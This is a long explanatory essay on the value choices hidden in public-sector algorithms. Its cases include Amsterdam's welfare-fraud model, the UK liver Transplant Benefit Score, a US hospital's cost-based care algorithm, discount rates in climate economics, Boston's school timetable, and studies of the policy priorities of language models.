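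| Reweighted model, old applications | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals about equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more often); Dutch nationals |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so chance could account for some of it. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, though the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. The city could easily have raised it, but that might not have removed the new bias. While preparing the pilot, the city told the public in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was a fair summary of the tests on old applications, but it was not true of the model in the pilot.

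### What the welfare recipients objected to

City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, in the autumn of 2021. In response to members' comments, the city cut the number of variables and dropped age. After two more meetings, the members still opposed the whole project. Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that they wanted to know whether it would help or harm them. They wrote to the city asking it to stop and said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights.

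The city gives a rather different account of this consultation in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which credits the committee with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The guidelines mention that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but not that the committee had asked it to. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the recipients as sharply critical. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the committee would ever have approved the model and thought there was too much emotion in the group.

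He may be right that no version of Smart Check would have satisfied the committee. But no choice of fairness measure could have answered its objection, either. These measures compare how often the city wrongly investigates people in different groups, and the committee objected to the city screening everyone in the first place. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home. Every honest applicant therefore got a needless visit, which made the false positive rate 100% for every group, but few of them would have called that policy an improvement.

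In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Members of the team wanted about another year to refine the model, but de Koning conceded that they could not be certain it didn't discriminate. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that some parties would have been right to criticise him. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants at Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a decision. By the city's own analysis, the caseworkers' decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

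### Does choosing a measure mean choosing a politics?

The city's participation page lists an article by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who argues that algorithmic fairness is political because it requires a choice between competing values, and that citizens should make that choice by deliberation. Amsterdam's experience seems to support him. But he assumes that the competing measures express competing views of fairness, and some philosophers deny this.

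Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) uses coins to show that a predictor's error rates can differ between two groups even when their base rates are equal. People are assigned at random to two rooms, and each gets a biased coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above a half. In the first room, ten people have coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten have coins with a 10% chance. In the second room, the chances are 60% for ten people and 40% for the other ten. We should expect ten heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Yet the predictor wrongly predicts heads for about 10% of the people whose coins land tails in the first room and about 40% in the second.

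Nobody in the second room has been treated unfairly. The predictor used the best possible information about each coin and ignored the rooms. Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, and his argument rules out every other statistical criterion he considers except calibration within groups. If he is right, the impossibility results don't force anyone to sacrifice one kind of fairness for another, and Northpointe had a better answer to ProPublica than many people thought.

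The argument is strong, but it relies on a predictor that gives the true odds. Amsterdam had only its staff's subjective labels. When the labels may be biased, a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate, even if the gap isn't unfair in itself.

Calibration also permits very unequal treatment. The council's AI could give every immigrant claimant a score of 0.3 and every native-born claimant 0.1, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.2, inspectors would visit every immigrant and nobody else. Hedden does not claim that calibration makes a tool fair, so he could condemn this one too, but a council that wants to rule it out needs some standard besides calibration.

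Accepting Hedden's view would change how the council describes its choice more than the choice itself. The councillors might agree that unequal error rates are not unfair and still disagree about whether to investigate 120 immigrants with correct claims to catch 180 errors. One might worry that immigrants will stop applying for benefits they need, and another that the council is wasting public money. Those disagreements are political whether or not anyone describes them in terms of fairness. Hedden's view is also contested, and an AI that built it into the tool without saying so would be taking a side on the council's behalf.

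In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green objects that the conflict between measures seems inescapable only because analysts study a single decision in isolation. He wants them to look at the inequalities that make base rates differ and at how much harm the decision does. In the council's case, some immigrants make mistakes because they can't read the form well. If translating it cut immigrants' error rate from 30% to 10%, the two groups would have equal base rates, which is one of the theorem's two exceptions. Chouldechova's formula would then give a false positive rate of 4.4% for both groups, with no change in the tool's reliability. The council could also write to flagged claimants before sending an inspector, so that those wrongly flagged would only have to post a reply. Hilde Weerts similarly argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*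 that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its deeper causes instead of adding "some optimization on top".

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. He also doubts that we can learn much about what happens to people from an algorithm's error rates. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, but the research he cites did not find that the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed. Narayanan considers fairness measures diagnostics at best, and thinks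 nobody should impose them as constraints.

As Narayanan says, how much disparity to accept is a question for democratic politics, and scholars can't settle it with a better definition. He thinks the public should be arguing about the whole system, including whether to use predictions at all, as the Participation Council tried to do.

Even if the council follows his advice and Green's, it must decide how to choose which claims to check in the meantime. The inspectors have claims to check on Monday, and a translated form may take a year to reduce errors. Whether they use the AI's tool, their own judgement or a lottery, they will wrongly investigate some share of the honest claimants in each group. A lottery would make those shares equal but find fewer errors per visit.

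## What the system is told to measure and predict

Amsterdam's fairness tests compared the model's flags with officials' labels of which applications were worth investigating. If those labels are a poor guide to what the city cares about, a model can pass every test and still flag the wrong people. Accuracy tests have the same weakness. Before anyone can train or test a tool, somebody has to decide which data will represent the policy aim.

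### From an aim to a column of data

Suppose a health service wants to do as much good as it can with too few donor livers. It must first define doing good, for example as adding years to patients' lives. Then it must choose a record that roughly measures this and decide how long a period to count. The result is the prediction target, or label. A model that predicts the label well counts as accurate, even if the label has little to do with the aim.

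Two health tools show how an aim becomes a label. One ranks British patients waiting for a liver, and the other picked American patients for a programme of extra care.

| Step | British livers | American extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Do the most good with scarce livers | Help the patients with the greatest needs |
| Concept | Life gained from a transplant | Future need for care |
| Available record | Survival of past patients | Insurance claims |
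| Time window | Five years | One year |
| Label | Days alive within five years | Total spending on the patient |

### Livers and the next five years

*Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that before March 2018, British transplant centres chose which of their own patients would receive a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, now ranks most adult patients in a single national list. Its policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (October 2025), traces the change to a working group that began in 2013. The group had to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it.

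Livers could go to the patients who would die soonest without one (need), those who would live longest with one (utility), or those for whom a transplant would make the biggest difference (benefit). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* recounts that benefit performed best in a simulation because it reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. But somebody had to choose those measures of success first, and a person who thinks the sickest should come first, however long they live afterwards, would have scored the options differently. These criteria can favor quite different patients. With kidneys, according to MIT's *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?*, healthier recipients tend to gain the most years. Transplant specialists still have to agree on whether to consider benefit at all, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation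 for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* acknowledges.

The British system calculates a Transplant Benefit Score each time a liver becomes available. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the patient's estimated survival over the next five years with this liver, minus the estimated survival over the same five years on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

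Five years is a parameter, and it matters a great deal. Take two invented patients whose futures we somehow know exactly.

| | Lives without a transplant | Lives with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 2 years | 30 years | 28 years | 3 years |
| Patient aged 65 | 6 months | 10 years | 9.5 years | 4.5 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain almost three times as much life. This happens even though the predictions are correct, because the score doesn't count anything after the fifth year and so treats 30 more years as equal to five. A ten-year limit would still put the older patient first, by 9.5 years to eight. The younger patient would come first only with a limit above 11.5 years.

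There is a decent argument for the short limit as a rough measure of urgency, though the working group chose a different concept. If the 65-year-old doesn't get this liver, he will probably die before another one comes, while the 30-year-old has two years in which to get one. Predictions also become less reliable the further ahead they go. However, the limit seems to have come from a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations to an official review of the scheme. The response also notes that the limit understates the benefit to younger people.

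### What happened to younger patients

The same response cites a 2024 study of how the score treats different ages. The researchers took the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002, added representative synthetic data, and calculated what the score would be. Older and younger patients had very different scores, even though they were equally ill by the standard British measure of severity.

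| Median, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, younger and older patients both come fairly close to the maximum of about 1,826 days, so the decades a young patient might live after that barely affect the score. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when they were too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high. The researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might distort these predictions, and a longer time limit would not correct that.

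A longer limit wouldn't necessarily favour the young either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which counts survival beyond five years, found a gain of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, and 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69. The youngest patients gained less than the middle-aged because they also lived longer without a transplant. These gains compare average survival among people who did and didn't get livers, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of them.

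The Edinburgh study modelled scores rather than counting offers. The website agediscrimination.info reported in 2023 that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, but that figure doesn't show how much of the difference the score caused. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it makes hard choices to save as many lives as possible, and some results support this. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates became about equal across ages. Its own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not suffer.

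The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the comparison can't show whether the score works.

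The authority has revised the score several times. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper on updating the estimates, reports that its advisers changed the years of patient registrations used as the model's baseline after unexpected results. Those years are a second time window, much less visible than the first. New estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 officials stopped counting hospital inpatient status in the scores of patients without cancer, though it had helped to predict survival. They also made an adjustment for liver cancer patients, whom the score had unintentionally disadvantaged.

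None of this changed the five-year limit. The patient organisations asked for more weight on years gained beyond it, a review of how the score uses age, and some account of quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. Those years count in full as survival on the waiting list, so they lower the score. According to *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement from PSC Support, a draft of the official review accepted much of this criticism. PSC Support is a charity for people with PSC, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The draft recommended a score based on need that included quality of life and did not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also conceded that few validated tools exist for measuring quality of life in these patients. Changes that advisers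 had already agreed had been pending for more than five years. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant reported that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review, and age was still in the published formula.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

In the American case, the problem was in the records the software used. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined software that a large hospital used to choose patients for a programme with extra nursing and appointments. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care over the next year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme.

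The researchers had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare how ill patients with the same score were. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both races, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care.

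The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another costs from avoidable emergencies and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. Among the 3% of patients each model scored highest, 14.1% were Black when the label was total costs and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. But the models' top groups differed by less than five percentage points in the share of total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions they captured. All three models looked like reasonable ways to find patients with high needs, so a team that compared only their performance could easily have missed that choosing chronic conditions over total costs nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the top group.

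The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with costs, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, and demanded that it show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Optum replied that the cost model was only one of several things hospitals should consider.

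The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The sickest patients also may not benefit most from extra nursing, so the choice between need and benefit remains.

### Ranking people when there is little to share

Even with a perfect measure of need, someone still has to decide how to use it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple rules. Strict ranking helps everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, while weighted shares give each category a fixed portion of the help.

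They illustrate the difference with shelter records from a large North American city, supposing that permanent housing is available for only 5% of the people in shelters and that families come before single adults. Strict ranking would then house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else. Nobody in this example decided to favour refugees, but more of them are in families. A policymaker might think a gap of about one percentage point is trivial, while a person waiting for a home might notice that refugees have a 26% better chance. If the city reserved 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults, the relative gap would be 13%.

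Scarcity is the usual reason for ranking people, but it is also when ranking can produce the largest relative gaps. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group's chances are 40 times as good. If another 1% of each group got help, the absolute gap would still be 39 percentage points, but the ratio would fall to about 20. Under strict ranking, the ratio can grow without limit as resources shrink, while under weighted shares it stays roughly constant as long as no category has all it needs.

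This is a reason to look at both measures, and Moon and Guha do not reject prioritization. Weighted shares also harm some people, since giving a home to a single adult leaves some family in a shelter. Moon and Guha's model covers only one round of allocation, so it does not account for the fact that a patient who misses a liver today may get one next month.

The British liver scheme already combines the two rules. A computer randomly assigns each liver to one of two groups of patients. There is a 90% chance that it goes to the main list, which ranks patients by the benefit score, and a 10% chance that it goes to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant bases the 10% on these patients' share of new registrations. Without that reserve, people whose disease causes severe suffering but doesn't shorten their lives much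 might never reach the top of the list.

### Whether to predict at all

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that many of these tools should not exist. They object to using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight important applications in detail.

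Wang and her co-authors object to bad proxies. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool, for example, predicts placement in foster care, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions. They would still object if the proxy were perfect, because knowing which pupils will drop out doesn't tell a school what would keep them there. Social outcomes are also hard to predict, and the people a tool is used on may differ from those in its training data. Predictions are hard to contest, too. A claimant can show an inspector her payslips, but she can't prove that she won't make a mistake next year. Wang and her co-authors found that their criticisms applied to all eight applications and that redesign could not easily resolve them, so they want developers to have to show that such a tool isn't harmful.

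One reply is that every administration needs some proxy. Waiting time in a queue stands in for need or fairness, and a surgeon who picks a patient relies on an impression of how the operation will go. Without the benefit score, doctors would still guess about survival, and their guesses might be harder to inspect. A donated liver also has to be given to someone quickly. The reply is weaker where the state could leave people alone, as the welfare recipients in Amsterdam wanted, or where it could use a present fact, such as a missing document, instead of a forecast.

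How well the outcome can be predicted also matters, and specialists disagree about this even for livers. According to the study of benefit for patients with and without liver cancer, doctors can accurately predict survival after a transplant. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, an ethics paper, describes confident predictions of this kind as difficult.

If a proxy is unavoidable, someone should at least have compared it with a better measure. The American hospital could have used its diagnosis records to find the problem with spending, and an agency without such records can check a random sample, as the French benefit offices do. A proxy is also much harder to defend when its errors fall mainly on people who already get less. Spending is a bad proxy by this standard, because patients who had received too little care got low scores and therefore less care in the future.

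The original reason for a proxy can also stop applying. A five-year limit made sense when there were no ten-year data, but more data now exist, so anyone who wants to keep the limit needs another reason, such as urgency. Patients should be able to find out that reason and dispute it. The draft review recommended an appeals process and a score calculator, both of which would help.

It also matters who has the final say. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the review's recommendations go to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers. Their expertise equips them to judge whether a ten-year prediction is reliable enough to use, but it helps much less in deciding how to weigh a 65-year-old's next few years against a 30-year-old's next few decades. Patients and Parliament have at least as good a claim to be heard on that question.

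## Weights, discount rates and the ranking of policies

The British liver score adds up only one kind of benefit, days of life. Most policies bring several kinds, and a computer can rank them only after somebody has combined those benefits into a single number. An objective function usually does this by multiplying the score on each goal by a weight and adding the results. The weights determine how much of one goal is worth giving up for more of another, so they reflect value judgments even when every forecast in the formula is correct.

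### One number from two goals

Suppose the council can afford either a new bus line or a programme to insulate homes. The bus line would bring residents benefits worth €10 million, of which €2 million would go to the poorest fifth. Insulation would bring €8 million, of which €5 million would go to the poorest fifth. The council's AI gives each policy a score:

score = (1 − w) × total gain + w × gain to the poorest

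The weight w can be anything from 0 to 1. The bus line scores 10 − 8w and insulation scores 8 − 3w.

| w | Bus line | Insulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

The ranking flips at w = 0.4. Few councillors would have an opinion about w itself, but they could argue about how much more a euro for a poor household is worth than a euro for anyone else. Gains to the poorest appear in both parts of the formula, so each of their euros counts in full, while everyone else's counts for 1 − w. At w = 0.4, a euro for a poor household is therefore worth 1.67 times as much. A councillor who thinks it is worth more than that should prefer insulation.

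A council that agrees on w can still get different rankings from it. Engineers often rescale each goal so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, which lets them add up goals measured in different units. With only these two policies, the rescaled ranking flips at a w of 0.5, so a council with a w of 0.4 would build the bus line. Suppose the council also considers a plan to repave the town square, worth €4 million in total and €1 million to the poorest. Nobody would pick this plan, because it is worse than both other policies on both goals, but it becomes the new 0 on both scales. The ranking then flips at 0.31, and the same council would insulate homes.

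In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score local climate policies on nine quality-of-life criteria and two others. They then ranked the policies with a standard formula that favors options close to the best score on each criterion and far from the worst. The ranking roughly matched one based on scores from students and a few faculty members. They offer such rankings as a first draft for public debate, which seems right, because people who agree on every score can still disagree about the weights.

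### The same choice over time

Governments also have to compare benefits that arrive at different times. They usually do this with a discount rate, r, which reduces a benefit's value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A benefit worth B in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today.

Suppose a council can spend the same amount on either repairing its drains, which will save €1 million 10 years from now, or building a flood wall, which will save €3 million 50 years from now. The wall is better only if the discount rate is below about 2.8%. The rate matters even more over longer periods. A loss of €1 million in 100 years is worth about €249,000 today at 1.4%, but only about €7,600 at 5%.

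Economists often derive the rate from a rule named after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which we count people's wellbeing less simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, and if η is 2, it is worth four times as much. The product ηg therefore discounts future gains because the people who receive them will probably be richer than we are.

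The best-known dispute over these terms concerns climate change. In *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006), a review for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, and called for strong, immediate action. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). He preferred a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of about 2% gives a rate of 5.5%. He wanted policy to tighten gradually. We can separate their disagreement about growth from the rest by combining each man's δ and η with each growth rate.

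| δ and η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of losing $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern's | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus's | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Growth is an empirical matter, though nobody can forecast it well a century ahead. Using the higher growth rate instead of Stern's halves the value of the loss, while using Nordhaus's δ and η instead of Stern's divides it by about 14. When Nordhaus ran his own climate model with Stern's δ and η, the optimal carbon tax was about ten times as high as with his own values.

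Stern considered δ an ethical term. He saw no reason to count people for less because they are born later, and he set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before they are born. Nordhaus objected that governments should not impose a philosopher's δ on the public. He chose δ and η so that the discount rate would match the returns people get on investments. He argued that if other investments earn 5.5%, putting the money into climate projects that earn less leaves our descendants poorer than they could have been.

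His argument has force if somebody invests the money elsewhere and gives the proceeds to the people harmed by climate change, but nobody has promised to do that. Market returns also reflect how people trade off their own consumption this year against next year, and future generations have no part in those trades. Although the returns are facts, using them to decide what we owe people in 2126 is an ethical choice, so Nordhaus's method involves an ethical choice just as Stern's does.

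A strong concern for the poor can count against spending on the future. Partha Dasgupta, an economist who accepted Stern's δ, thought that an η of 1 showed too little concern about inequality. But a higher η raises the discount rate when future generations are richer, which weakens the case for spending on them now.

η also applies to the bus line. If the poorest fifth have half the income of other residents, an η of 1 makes a euro to them count twice as much as a euro to anyone else, which is above the 1.67 at which insulation ranks first. A council could easily use that η for its flood wall and a w of 0.2 for its bus line without noticing that the two imply different values for a poor person's euro.

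### Equality multiplied by productivity

Some objective functions multiply goals instead of adding them. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a small simulated economy in which AI agents gather materials, trade them and build houses to earn money. An AI planner sets the tax rates and learns from the results while the agents learn how to respond. The planner's objective is to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, and productivity is total income.

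The planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with an economy without taxes, so the product of the two rose by about 31%. It also set a higher top tax rate than the human-designed schedules in the comparison, which were the American federal income tax and one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

Multiplying equality by output is itself a choice of weights, because it makes a 1% loss of output acceptable whenever equality rises by slightly more than 1%. Someone who cares more about output could raise it to a power before multiplying. With these results, the economy without taxes would come out ahead once that power exceeded about 3.3. That is a lot of weight on output, so the planner's result is fairly robust within the simulation, but a libertarian who gives equality no value would still reject it.

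A later version, *The AI Economist* (2021), also tried a second objective, which adds up everyone's welfare and gives more weight to people with low incomes. The Saez tax always beat the American one on this objective, but the American tax often did better on equality times productivity. The planner did best on both because it could redesign its taxes for whichever formula the researchers gave it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the planner's lead over the Saez tax in one four-agent economy at 12% on equality times productivity and 8% on weighted welfare. The survey cautions that the ranking depends on the choice of welfare formula, and that the simulated agents can respond only in ways the programmers allowed, which don't include moving abroad.

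### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools held a contest to redesign their bus system, then tried to put the winning MIT team's optimised timetable into practice. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes a timetable meant to start high schools later so that teenagers could sleep, get younger children home before dark, spread good start times fairly across racial groups, and reduce the cost of the buses. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to keep transport costs down.

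By these measures the plan succeeded. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students started school between 8 and 9 a.m., and they were the only group for whom this was the most common start time. The new timetable gave about 54% of students in every major racial group a start between 8 and 9. But it also changed the start times of 84% of schools, moving some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15.

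The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but hadn't made clear how far individual schools' times would move. When it published the timetable in December 2017, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against it, and protesters drowned out the superintendent, Tommy Chang, at a school committee meeting. One father told WHDH that his daughter's 2 p.m. dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to return to work (*Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*). Others objected to paying for more after-school care. Chang withdrew the new times within weeks. In a letter reproduced in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he said the schedule would have met its academic goal, but conceded that it disrupted families more than the district had intended.

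Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, later told K-12 Dive that it is hard for parents to see the big picture when their own children lose out. Joichi Ito, also at MIT, thought that people would have accepted the timetable if they had understood what it was optimising. This is probably partly true, since the team noticed that most critics at the meeting came from richer parts of the city. However, two civil rights groups, the local branch of the NAACP and a lawyers' organisation, also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility and would find the new hours harder to manage. Equalising start times across races, as the plan did, does not necessarily equalise the difficulty of adapting to them.

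The Regulatory Review's essay suggests that the team could have run the program again with more weight on keeping existing times, especially for families with children at different schools, but acknowledges that more stability would have meant less equity. The district kept the new bus routes, which cut nearly 50 buses' worth of routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It gave up as much as $15 million in savings and the fairer distribution when it dropped the new start times.

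The decision alone is weak evidence of what Boston valued. The city may have valued undisturbed family routines above both of those gains, or it may have given way simply because the protests were loud.

### Recovering the weights behind an existing rule

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a more careful way to infer values from decisions. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. The government ranked households in poor villages by a poverty score, and indigenous households ranked higher than others. The ranking alone can't show whether the government favoured these households or whether they gained more from the money.

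The method therefore needs three inputs: the ranking, an estimate of how much each household gains, and a list of the characteristics for which the policy might favour a household. It assumes that the policy values helping a household at

welfare weight × (a + b₁ × change in consumption + b₂ × change in children's sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days)

The welfare weight depends on the listed characteristics, such as income and indigenous status. The three b terms are the weights on outcomes, and a is the value of giving families the money regardless of the outcomes. Because families choose how to spend the cash, each b measures how far the policy's valuation of an outcome differs from the family's own.

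The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join the programme first. Björkegren and colleagues compared them with the 186 that joined later to predict the gains for different kinds of household. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 15% and reduced children's sick days, but had little effect on school attendance. The researchers then estimated the weights that would make the government's actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely, given those predicted gains. They also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about whom such a programme should favour.

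| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight | Residents' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Each additional household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.07 |

A positive number means that the characteristic increases the weight given to a household's welfare, and 0.10 means an increase of roughly 10%. Indigenous households ranked higher because they gained more from the programme. Once the method accounts for those larger gains, the ranking implies that their welfare counted for about a sixth less than that of other households. If the government had weighted everyone's welfare equally, indigenous households would have ranked much higher still. The programme did give more weight to the welfare of poorer, larger and less educated households.

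More surprisingly, the ranking implies that children's health and schooling account for less than 1% of the policy's value, although official documents emphasised them. About 55% comes from simply providing the money and 45% from higher consumption, which seems to count for more in the policy than it did for the families. The estimates for health and schooling are imprecise, though, so they are weak evidence that officials didn't care about these outcomes.

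The researchers also calculated whom the programme would have favoured under other weights. A government that cared only about school attendance would have put richer and smaller households first, while one that cared only about consumption would have put poor and indigenous households first. Average consumption in the two cases would have differed by only about 2%. As with the American hospital's choice of prediction target, the choice of weights could have greatly changed who benefited without much change in the averages.

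The method can't recover what officials intended. They may have been wrong about who would gain, or considered signs of need that no survey recorded. The method also assumes that effects outside the three outcomes carried no weight in the policy. If every household gained equally, the data could not distinguish favouring a group from valuing what the group gains. And if every characteristic that predicts gains could also be a reason to favour a household, every possible ranking would fit some set of weights. The researchers avoid this by assuming that the government didn't care for its own sake about details such as how many women aged 20 to 34 live in a house. That is plausible for PROGRESA, but analysts have to defend a similar assumption each time they use the method.

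The method itself also contains a value-laden parameter. The main results measure consumption in logarithms, which amounts to setting η at 1. When Björkegren and colleagues counted every peso equally instead, the weight on indigenous households became slightly favourable. An earlier version, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), had concluded that the policy weighted these households about 12% less. The 2025 paper claims only that the policy did not give them a higher weight. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' summary for a general audience, suggests that campaigners could run such audits without a government's permission and take the results to a public hearing. They would need good evidence of who gains, ideally from a randomised pilot, which most programmes never have.

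### What language models choose

If the council asks a language model whether to build the bus line or insulate homes, the model may answer without stating a weight. Researchers can still estimate which priorities its answers favour by asking it many such questions. Two studies have done this for national policy, though neither shows that a government has adopted a model's answers.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a social budget of $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany. The prompt told each model that it was a public policy expert, described the country's main problems, and listed 72 spending lines in 12 areas. Each model answered six times per country, which gave 48 budgets. The table compares the models' averages with the study's figures for actual European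 spending. The last column shows what each area would get from an equal split among the 72 lines.

| Area | Models' average | European spending | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15% | 40–45% | 7% |
| Health | 19% | 25–30% | 15% |
| Children and family | 6% | 8–10% | 8% |
| Employment | 11% | 5–6% | 10% |
| Housing | 9% | 1–3% | 10% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions, rather than real budgets. The set-up could also explain much of the gap. The prompt mentioned housing shortages in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain. The models had to fund education, for which the European figures list nothing, and that left less for pensions. The averages for housing and employment are also close to an equal split, so the researchers may have influenced the result by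 giving housing seven lines and pensions five.

Actual spending is not the correct answer either. Pensions take up so much of the budget because of promises governments made decades ago, and some voters would like to spend less on them. Calling the models' share for pensions too low assumes those voters are wrong.

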